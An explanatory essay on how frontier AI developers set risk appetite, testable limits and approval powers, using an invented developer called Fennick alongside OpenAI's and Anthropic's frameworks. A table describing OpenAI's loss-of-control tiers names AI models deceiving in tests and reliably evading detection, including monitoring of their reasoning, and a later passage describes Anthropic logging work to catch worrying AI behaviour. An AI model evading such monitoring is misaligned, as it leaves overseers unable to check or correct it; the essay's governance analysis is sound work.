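# Enforcing a Company's Decisions on AI Risk and Checking That Its Rules Are Applied Consistently

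## What risk appetite is and how it is meant to reach the people doing the work

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that a company's leaders decide in advance to accept in pursuit of its aims. A bank's board, for example, decides how much money the bank may risk losing in a bad year in return for the profit it hopes to make from lending. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar decision about different harms. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, or an AI system working inside the developer might cause damage without being told to.

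In either business, the decision is worth little until it changes employees' everyday work. Boards meet a few times a year, while engineers may change a model or its safeguards several times a week. The board's decision has to pass through executives, written policies, team rules and approvals before it reaches those engineers. Enforcing a risk appetite means keeping the decision's meaning unchanged through all of these layers and checking that it has reached every team.

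### Capacity, appetite, limits and profile

Banks have the best-developed vocabulary for risk appetite. After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors faulted some boards for failing to set an acceptable level of risk, measure it and keep to it. In response, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, published *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), chiefly for the largest banks. It includes common definitions because the same words meant different things from country to country and sometimes within a single bank.

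Risk capacity is the most risk a bank can take on with its current resources without breaking its legal requirements or failing its customers. Risk appetite is the total amount and types of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide this appetite among business lines, legal entities and kinds of risk. The risk profile is an assessment of the risk the bank actually carries at a given time.

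Suppose a bank could lose $10 billion before breaching its capital rules, which is its capacity. Its board agrees to put no more than $6 billion at risk, which is its appetite, and sets limits of $3 billion for mortgage lending and $2 billion for trading. If the mortgage business stands to lose $2.5 billion and the trading desk $2.3 billion, the bank's risk profile is $4.8 billion. The bank as a whole is well within its appetite, but the trading desk is over its limit. When a desk needs a higher limit, the Financial Stability Board allows the bank to raise its capacity, cut risk in another business, or transfer part of a limit that another business is not using (here, mortgage lending has $0.5 billion unused), provided senior management or the board agrees.

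This bookkeeping works because losses on mortgages and losses on trading are both measured in dollars. AI developers have no such common unit. The chance that a model helps a would-be poisoner and the chance that an AI agent corrupts the company's own code do not obviously add up to a budget that a board could divide among product teams. Risk capacity is even harder to apply to AI developers, since a bank's capital measures what the bank can absorb, and most of the damage from a severe AI accident would fall on people outside the company. AI developers can still require that somebody be able to check each limit, even if the limits are not shares of a total. The Financial Stability Board wants limits that people can assess in qualitative terms even for risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation, and it rules out limits that are "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective".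 For an AI developer, then, a risk limit is a testable boundary, derived from the risk appetite, that a team, model or product may not cross without a decision from above.

Other standard-setters define these terms slightly differently. COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies whose guidance many companies follow, defines risk appetite broadly, as the risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. It uses "tolerance" to mean the acceptable variation in performance against a particular objective. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines appetite as the risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain, but its general risk standard, ISO 31000, makes more use of "risk criteria", which organisations use to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

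The bigger difference is in how "risk" is defined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI. That choice makes sense because, under the broader definition, a company could record in its risk register that safety testing might delay a launch and treat this as the same kind of risk as the launch hurting someone.

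Some specialists doubt the whole idea of risk appetite. Norman Marks, who writes on risk management and auditing, calls it "a flawed concept", though he accepts that many firms have to practise it. One reason to sympathise with him is that a statement about a company's total risk does very little to help someone make a single decision. Most of the work is in translating that statement into guidance for individual decisions.

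### One decision, followed down and back up

Fennick is an invented frontier developer, and all its figures, here and in later examples, are illustrative. It has one main model, which three teams use. The consumer assistant team runs a chat app for the public. The developer API team sells access to other companies, whose software sends requests to the model through a programming interface (an API). The internal research agents team has no customers. It runs the model as agents that write code and carry out experiments inside Fennick with little human supervision.

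Fennick's board is worried about biological weapons. Its decision travels like this:

1. The board decides that Fennick will accept only a very small chance of giving an untrained person real help towards a biological weapon, whatever the revenue at stake. That is the risk appetite.
2. The chief executive and the chief risk officer turn it into a risk limit. Nobody may run a version of the model, for users inside or outside the company, if its safeguards let through more than 5 of 1,000 dangerous requests that biologists have written for the purpose.
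3. In the company's policy, the same two executives name the people who run this test, require a fresh run whenever the model or its safeguards change, and make the result a gate, meaning a point that work may not pass until a named person has approved it.
4. Each team writes a working rule of its own. The assistant team attaches a test result to every release of the app, the API team keeps the safeguards switched on for every customer, and the research agents team sends its agents' requests through the same safeguards even though no outsider will ever see the answers.
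5. An engineer on the API team wants to replace the filter that screens requests with a faster one. She runs the test, the new filter lets through 9 of the 1,000, and she does not release it.

The news then has to reach the board. The engineer tells her team lead the same day, and the lead tells the chief risk officer's staff, who find out that the assistant team was planning to adopt the same filter the following week. The chief risk officer's monthly report to the chief executive lists the filter among the results that came close to or exceeded the limit, and the board receives a shorter version each quarter. The board can use these reports to get an idea of Fennick's risk profile. The filter never reached a customer, so nobody has committed a breach, which is a departure from a rule or limit without permission. If the engineer had released it anyway, the board would have needed to know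 well before the end of the quarter.

The Financial Stability Board says that business line leaders in banks must promptly escalate breaches of their limits to the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer must take any material breach that could push the bank past its risk appetite to the chief executive and the board, and the chief executive must have a policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of serious breaches. The Financial Stability Board also notes that boards that approve the appetite statement tend to understand it better than boards that only "receive" or "note" it, so it encourages supervisors to check board minutes for signs that directors did more than rubber-stamp management's proposal.

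It also recommends using employee surveys, independent reviews and internal reporting to compare how senior leaders and junior staff see things. An AI developer could easily do the same. For example, Fennick's chief risk officer could ask twenty engineers across the three teams what the biology limit is and what they would do if a test exceeded it.

### Those who do the work, those who watch it and those who audit

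Many companies, in banking and elsewhere, divide these duties using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line does the work and owns the risks that come with it. The second line sets the rules, monitors whether people follow them and challenges decisions that look wrong. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of the other two lines' work and tells the board whether they are doing it properly. At Fennick, the product and research teams are the first line, the chief risk officer's staff are the second, and a small audit group whose head answers to the board is the third.

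The Financial Stability Board's principles divide the work in much the same way, though they do not use the name. Business leaders manage their own risk and may not interfere with the chief risk officer's independent duties. The chief risk officer monitors the limits separately. Internal auditors assess, among other things, whether people identify, escalate and report breaches properly, both across the institution and in each business line.

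The roles are kept separate because a team that wants to ship has an interest in reading a borderline result favorably, and the risk staff who chose the test have an interest in believing it is a good one. Auditors have neither interest, but they are further from the work. That may be a serious handicap in AI, because few people are well qualified to judge whether a biology test means anything, and many of them probably work on the teams being tested.

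### Safety frameworks

AI developers rarely publish anything called a risk appetite framework. Their nearest equivalent is the safety framework, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a document setting out how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models before and during deployment. Most are built around capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a new decision when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework, for example, previously had a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

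METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). At the summit, sixteen companies promised to assess and manage severe risks in this way, and four more joined later. The number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve by the count of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

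The number of developers with a published framework seems to have stayed at twelve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks in September 2026 and found twelve developers with one. Of the other Seoul signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework. It also lists IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Some strong developers have never published a framework, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. Companies with frameworks keep rewriting them. By July 2026, Anthropic's had reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4.

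A bank's framework contains a risk appetite statement, a set of limits and an outline of who is responsible for what. Most of the twelve AI safety frameworks have some version of the last two, but they lack a complete appetite statement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting development in eight, and some provision for accountability in all twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria, drawn largely from older high-risk industries, and found that none expressed the risk it would accept as a probability together with a severity. OpenAI came fairly close by setting a level at which it counts harm as severe: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions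 of dollars. But it did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it refused to proceed.

So the published chain tends to start at Fennick's second step, with a boundary but no stated risk appetite. An outsider can ask whether a model crossed the threshold, but has no stated appetite to judge the threshold itself against. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit statement of acceptable risk would also make it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards.

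The second and third lines also appear weak. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers a score of zero for internal audit and found no established central function coordinating AI risk management at any of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the closest equivalent to a chief risk officer, but they could not tell whether the post belonged with the people who make decisions or the people who challenge those decisions. The scores cover only published text, and a company may well employ auditors it never mentions. Company practice may also be changing. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to "robust internal controls" and independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

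### Where the chain breaks

A decision can get lost between the board and the engineer in four places.

The limit itself may be too vague to test. Suppose Fennick's executives had written only "no meaningful help to an untrained person". The engineer's 9 failures in 1,000 would not show whether the filter met that limit, and she and her team lead could both release it in good faith. Real frameworks are often this vague. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve at 10% or below for quantitative thresholds, and they give "meaningful uplift", used without defining "meaningful", as a typical phrase. Because the science is young, a precise number may be wrong. That is a reason to revise the number often or to name a person who will judge the case, but not to leave the limit vague, since a vague limit does not help the engineer decide whether to release the filter.

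A clear limit still fails if nobody has the authority to stop work that exceeds it. Fennick's engineer held back her own release, but if the head of the API team had promised a large customer the faster filter by Friday, someone outside the team would have needed the power to refuse without being overruled. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives. They also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

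Bad news may also fail to reach senior managers. A team lead might rerun a test until it passes and report only the last result. It can also happen when everyone is honest, if each of Fennick's teams has one or two marginal results in a quarter and judges its own to be tolerable, but nobody sees all the results together. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "structural secrecy" when explaining the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In Zhu's summary, ordinary specialisation keeps every part of an organisation from seeing the total of the organisation's deviations. If Vaughan is right, even a company with honest staff needs someone whose job is to combine the teams' reports.

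Finally, a company may apply the rule to some teams and not to others. Fennick's research agents team could argue that the biology limit is there to protect the public from products, and that its agents are not a product. This would be a scope decision, meaning a decision about whether a rule applies to a given model, product or change, and it might be reasonable. The danger is that the team makes it alone and writes nothing down. This is likely to happen with internal use, because there is no launch date by which the team must decide. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Fennick's board would see good results from two teams and miss the third, which never ran the test, unless someone compared the list of teams that had reported with the list of teams that use the model.

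## Turning a risk appetite into limits that teams can test

Fennick's executives turned the board's "only a very small chance" into a limit of 5 dangerous requests in 1,000, but they could as easily have written 1 or 50. To defend the number, they need a way to translate the risk the board accepts into the test result an engineer has to achieve. They could calculate the limit from a stated probability of harm, or they could describe dangerous abilities in words and have people judge whether a model has them and whether its safeguards are good enough.

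### Calculating a limit from an accepted probability

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation, borrowing heavily from aviation and nuclear power. It starts with a list of risks. A developer takes the known ones from the research literature, and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Testers then probe the model without a fixed script to look for unlisted risks. They might notice, for example, that a model which learned little about pathogens in training becomes useful to a poisoner once it can read a very long document in a single prompt.

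The company next turns its risk appetite into a risk tolerance, a numerical level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance that combines a probability with a severity, such as less than a certain percentage chance of a certain amount of economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a probability attached to a described event. Their example is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

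They would prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Until a regulator does the same for AI, they want each developer to state its own tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

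The developer then models the paths to harm. Nuclear engineers use event trees, which follow the consequences of something going wrong, and fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its possible causes. For a biological attack, the steps might be that somebody decides to try, gets help from the model, makes the agent and releases it. Experts estimate how likely each step is. Campos and colleagues suggest Delphi surveys, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The developer might ask them which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. A set of such tasks makes a test whose scores can be linked to real-world risk.

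Such a score is a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how large a risk is. The developer pairs it with a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests blocked. Each pair forms a rule that if the model's score reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level. Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and the score, it uses the risk model to work out how good the safeguards must be. Few safeguards work against the worst risks, so Campos and colleagues expect developers often to do the calculation in reverse, starting from the safeguards they have and working out how capable a model those safeguards allow. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development stops until they can.

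Before the final training run, the developer can set the tolerance, build the risk model, choose the thresholds and forecast which safeguards it will need. Only the measurements and the search for unlisted risks have to wait until the model exists. This timing probably matters as much as the mathematics, because a company that learns which safeguards it needs only after finishing the model will be under great pressure to decide that it needs fewer.

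### A worked example

Suppose Fennick's board accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody uses its model to cause a mass-casualty event. Fennick's experts estimate that 20 people or groups a year will make a serious attempt with the model, and that 1% of them would succeed if it gave them unrestricted help. (These figures, like all of Fennick's, are illustrative.)

Without safeguards, Fennick should expect 20 × 1% = 0.2 such events a year, or one every five years. The board's tolerance is 2,000 times smaller than that. So the safeguards may fail in at most 1 attempt in 2,000:

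0.0001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005, or 0.05%

Strictly, the 1% should include only successes that the model adds, since a few attackers might have managed with textbooks.

The 1% figure also applies to a model of a particular ability, and a weaker model would help less. Fennick's experts therefore estimate a success rate for each range of scores on a test of laboratory skills, and the same division gives the limit for each range.

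| Model's score on the laboratory test (key risk indicator) | Attempts that would succeed with unrestricted help | Attempts the safeguards may let through (key control indicator) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 0.0005% | 100%, so the model needs no safeguards |
| 30% to 59% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 60% to 79% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 80% or more | 1% | 0.05% |

Fennick's limit is 5 in 1,000 because its current model scores 70%. If the next model is likely to score 85%, the teams will know well in advance that they need safeguards ten times as good.

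Checking the 0.05% limit is harder than calculating it. If the biologists write 1,000 test requests and the filter stops every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Fennick would need roughly 6,000 requests with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%.

One attempt can also involve many requests, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of getting through, about 5% of attackers who tried 100 times would get at least one answer. But Fennick might close the account after a few refusals, and one answer is unlikely to be enough to build a weapon. The request test is a reasonable check on each change to the filter, but Fennick also needs testers to act out whole attempts to learn how the rate of answered requests relates to the rate of successful attempts.

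The limit also depends on the estimates behind it. If 10% of attackers would succeed rather than 1%, the safeguards can fail no more than 0.005% of the time. If Fennick had built its safeguards to the 0.05% standard, it would be running a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year while reporting 1 in 10,000 to its board. The result is the same if there are 200 attempts a year instead of 20. If both estimates are ten times too low, the risk is 1 in 100, a hundred times what the board agreed to. If the true success rate is only 0.1%, Fennick has been holding its filter to a standard ten times stricter than it needed, and has probably turned away many legitimate biologists as a result.

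### Dividing the tolerance among products

The board's figure covers the whole company, but three teams use the model. Suppose each team treats the 1 in 10,000 as its own limit, expects 20 attempts on its product and builds safeguards that fail 0.05% of the time. Every team would pass its test without breaking a rule, but Fennick's total risk would be about 3 in 10,000, three times the board's tolerance.

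A bank would divide its risk appetite among its businesses in dollars. An AI developer can divide a yearly probability among its teams in much the same way, within a single kind of harm. Fennick could give each team a third of the tolerance, or 1 in 30,000. With 20 attempts each, safeguards could then be allowed to fail about 0.017% of the time.

Splitting the tolerance into equal thirds doesn't account for how exposed each product is. The research agents have no outside users, so perhaps only 2 of the 60 attempts a year would come through them, with 30 through the assistant and 28 through the API. Fennick could instead calculate one failure rate from all 60 attempts and apply it to every product. That rate is again 0.017%, but the tolerance is now divided in proportion to exposure, with about half going to the assistant and very little to the research agents. A single rate is also easy to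 check because every team has the same number to meet.

A company may have good reasons to set different rates for different teams. Some API customers are biology companies whose ordinary work sets off the filter, so the API team might ask for a failure rate of 0.03%. The other two teams would then have to lower theirs to 0.005% to keep the total within the tolerance. The request lets the chief risk officer decide whether this trade between teams is worth making. If the API team loosened its filter without asking, the other teams would not know that they had to make up for it.

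Someone therefore has to track the total risk, which changes when the company launches a fourth product in June or when an attacker gives up on the assistant and moves to the API. Risks also add up across the industry. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and if ten developers each allowed themselves a risk of 1 in 10,000, society would face about 1 in 1,000. This seems a strong reason for a regulator to set the tolerance, since no developer can see or control the total.

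### Describing the limit in words

The largest developers have not published limits calculated in this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closer than most. It explains how the company meets California's and the European Union's rules for the most capable models. It counts a harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in use. OpenAI notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

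To judge how close a model is to causing such harm, OpenAI sorts its abilities into tiers.

| Tier | Chemical and biological weapons | Hacking | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Handles multi-step tasks but not at expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
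| 2 | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Beats the best experts at most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

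OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, with score levels fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier. Because a high score does not prove that it has, OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert testing and outside evaluations before making a "holistic judgment". It treats each measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, since better prompting or tools may bring out more. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

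This last practice puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. If Fennick's next model scored 77% on the laboratory test, and the biologists thought better prompting might add five points, Fennick would apply the 0.05% limit straight away. The drawback is that some models will get stronger safeguards than they need. The practice also protects only against errors in measuring the model, so it would not help if the experts had misjudged how many attackers there are.

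After that, OpenAI considers residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above "acceptable levels". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but does not publish the probability it would accept. Outsiders can get a good idea from the tiers of which abilities worry OpenAI, but much less of an idea of how much risk it would take with a model that had them.

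Anthropic has moved further away from fixed limits. Its earlier policies tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which were set packages of safeguards. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it asks for a "strong argument". For a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects such an argument to need precautions against theft and restrictions that are hard to get around, but it does not say how hard the restrictions must be to get around. A structured argument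 of this kind, backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is called a safety case.

Anthropic recognizes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, so it would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. The requirement to make a strong argument is also part of a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its plans for what it will do regardless of competitors are more modest but easier to check. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it deployed.

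### Are the numbers worth having?

The main objection to the calculated limit is that its inputs are guesses. Aviation regulators can count failures over many millions of flight hours, but nobody has enough data on mass-casualty attacks carried out with an AI model's help to tell whether 1% or 10% of attackers succeed. Yet 0.05% looks like a measurement, and a board may well treat it as one. An executive who wants to launch could also double the permitted failure rate by lowering the estimated success rate from 1% to 0.5%, and it would be very hard to show that the new estimate was worse than the old one.

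Campos and colleagues reply that developers set a tolerance whether they mean to or not. A company that releases a model with a particular filter has accepted some level of risk, and most outsiders cannot work out what it is. If Fennick released its next model with the old filter, which fails 0.5% of the time, it would be accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass-casualty event each year. A director who saw that figure could object to it or ask where the 20 attempts came from, which would be much harder to do if the filter were simply described as robust.

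That is a good reason to write the guesses down, but writing them down does not make them accurate. A tenfold error is quite possible, so Fennick should not treat 0.05% as safe and 0.06% as dangerous. It would do better to treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, build in a margin and redo the calculation whenever it learns more about an input.

Limits written in words have an advantage when a danger arises that nobody modelled. A panel judging whether an argument is strong can consider an ability discovered last week, while a table of scores has no column for it. But two teams can in good faith read a word such as "meaningful" differently. A numerical limit such as 0.05% settles what the result has to be, though the teams can still argue about whether the test is fair.

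Whether to use arguments or numbers depends largely on how often people have to make the decision. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and specialists can spend weeks on the argument in each. Fennick's API engineer may change a filter on any working day and cannot write a safety case first. The obvious arrangement is for senior people to argue in words about whether a new model is safe enough and which safeguards it needs, and then give the teams numbers for everyday changes. The stated tolerance is still useful to directors, who can compare the argument with it.

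### When has a model crossed the line?

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, combines a number with a good deal of judgment. The fear is that such acceleration would very quickly bring on other dangerous abilities. In November 2026, the company decided that it had met this threshold.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or more computing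 power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at the doubled rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold. Researchers could get twice as much done without producing a gain that large.

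In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

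METR published its own estimate on November 5, after eleven weeks of work at the company, including about fifteen staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

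The main measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, METR estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

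METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

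Even people who knew the subject well disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the project, compared the public report with the policy and wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it looked to her as if the company already had. Most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that it had not done so by July 15, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

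Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold when it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 10, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Eight days earlier, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based the November 10 decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a safety report dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety report's judgment concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

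The words "or expect" allowed Anthropic to decide before it had proof. This is useful because benchmarks measure finished models, after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will get its warning late. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had, in the past, recognized a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

But forecasts are harder for outsiders to examine than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not discuss material that included forecasts for future models. The policy also does not specify how soon an expected doubling must occur. This is less troubling when a company uses a forecast to declare a threshold met, since it has little to gain from doing so too early. The company would have a strong incentive to believe a forecast that it would stay below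 the threshold, and that forecast would be just as hard to check.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plans then include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It has promised to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Under the method of Campos and colleagues, development would instead wait until the safeguards reached the required level.

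The episode also shows that a numerical threshold does little to settle whether it has been crossed when estimates fall on both sides of it. The threshold was 2, and the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the models and methods used. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. Under that practice, Anthropic would probably have had to declare the threshold met in August, when it said in a private report that a factor above 2 was plausible.

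Fennick can settle some of this before it has any results. For each threshold, it should write down which test it will use, which models count, what baseline it will compare them with and what happens if the margin of error includes the limit. If it allows forecasts, it should also record each one on the day of the decision, with the date by which it should come true, so that a reviewer can later check how accurate the forecasts were.

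## Who may approve, object and stop

Fennick can settle its tests and baselines in advance, but people still have to decide what to do with the results. Suppose its next model scores 77% on the laboratory test. The safeguards seem to let through about 0.04% of attempts, just inside the limit, though testers have simulated too few attempts to be sure. The assistant team wants to launch the model on Monday.

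Someone has to propose the release, and someone has to approve or refuse it. A biologist who distrusts the test needs a way to raise an objection that the decision-maker cannot ignore. If the model does something alarming after release, even on a Saturday night, someone has to be able to stop the model. Fennick should assign these four powers separately, because each partly checks the others.

### The four powers

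The head of the assistant team should make the proposal, since she knows what she wants to release and will have to work under any conditions attached to it. The chief risk officer's staff should not write it for her, because people who have spent a month building the case for a release will find it harder to see its flaws.

One named person or body should be responsible for approval, so that nobody can later claim they thought another department had agreed. The approver should not be the head of the assistant team or anyone else whose bonus depends on Monday's launch. Internal auditors should not approve the launch either, because they would then have to audit their own decision. The chief executive is a hard case because they probably know more about the company as a whole than anyone else, but they also answer to investors for its revenue.

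An objection obliges the approver to reply in writing before the release goes ahead, but it does not otherwise block the release. Both the objection and the reply go to the board. Fennick's biologists, security staff and risk staff should all be able to object, and so should the other two teams. The proposer should have no say in who may object, and the approver should not be able to keep an objection from the board. Giving every specialist a veto would probably work worse, though it would be simpler, because people with vetoes come under heavy pressure not to use them, while a biologist who is only asking for an answer can object on a hunch.

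Stopping a model has to be much faster than approving it or objecting to it. The engineer on duty should be able to switch it off within minutes, on suspicion alone, without first finding the person who approved it. The approver should not control the switch, because their reputation already depends partly on the model being safe. Every restart should need a new approval from someone other than the engineer. A mistaken stop would then interrupt service for a few hours, and a dangerous model would be restarted only if at least two people were wrong.

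### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the power to approve with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current on December 2, internal experts draft each risk report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The two officers receive both the report and the criticism, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The policy does not require the two officers to answer the criticism.

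They need permission in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but still want to proceed on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Singling out this argument makes sense because almost any developer could use it at almost any time.

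The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", but it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise decide without the board. The approval also applies to the periodic risk report, not to each release. When Anthropic starts using a powerful new model internally between reports, the next report discusses whether that decision was reasonable.

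The Trust's main power is over the board's membership. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The policy doesn't let the Trust block an ordinary release, so if the Trust disagreed with the chief executive, it would have to work through the directors it had chosen.

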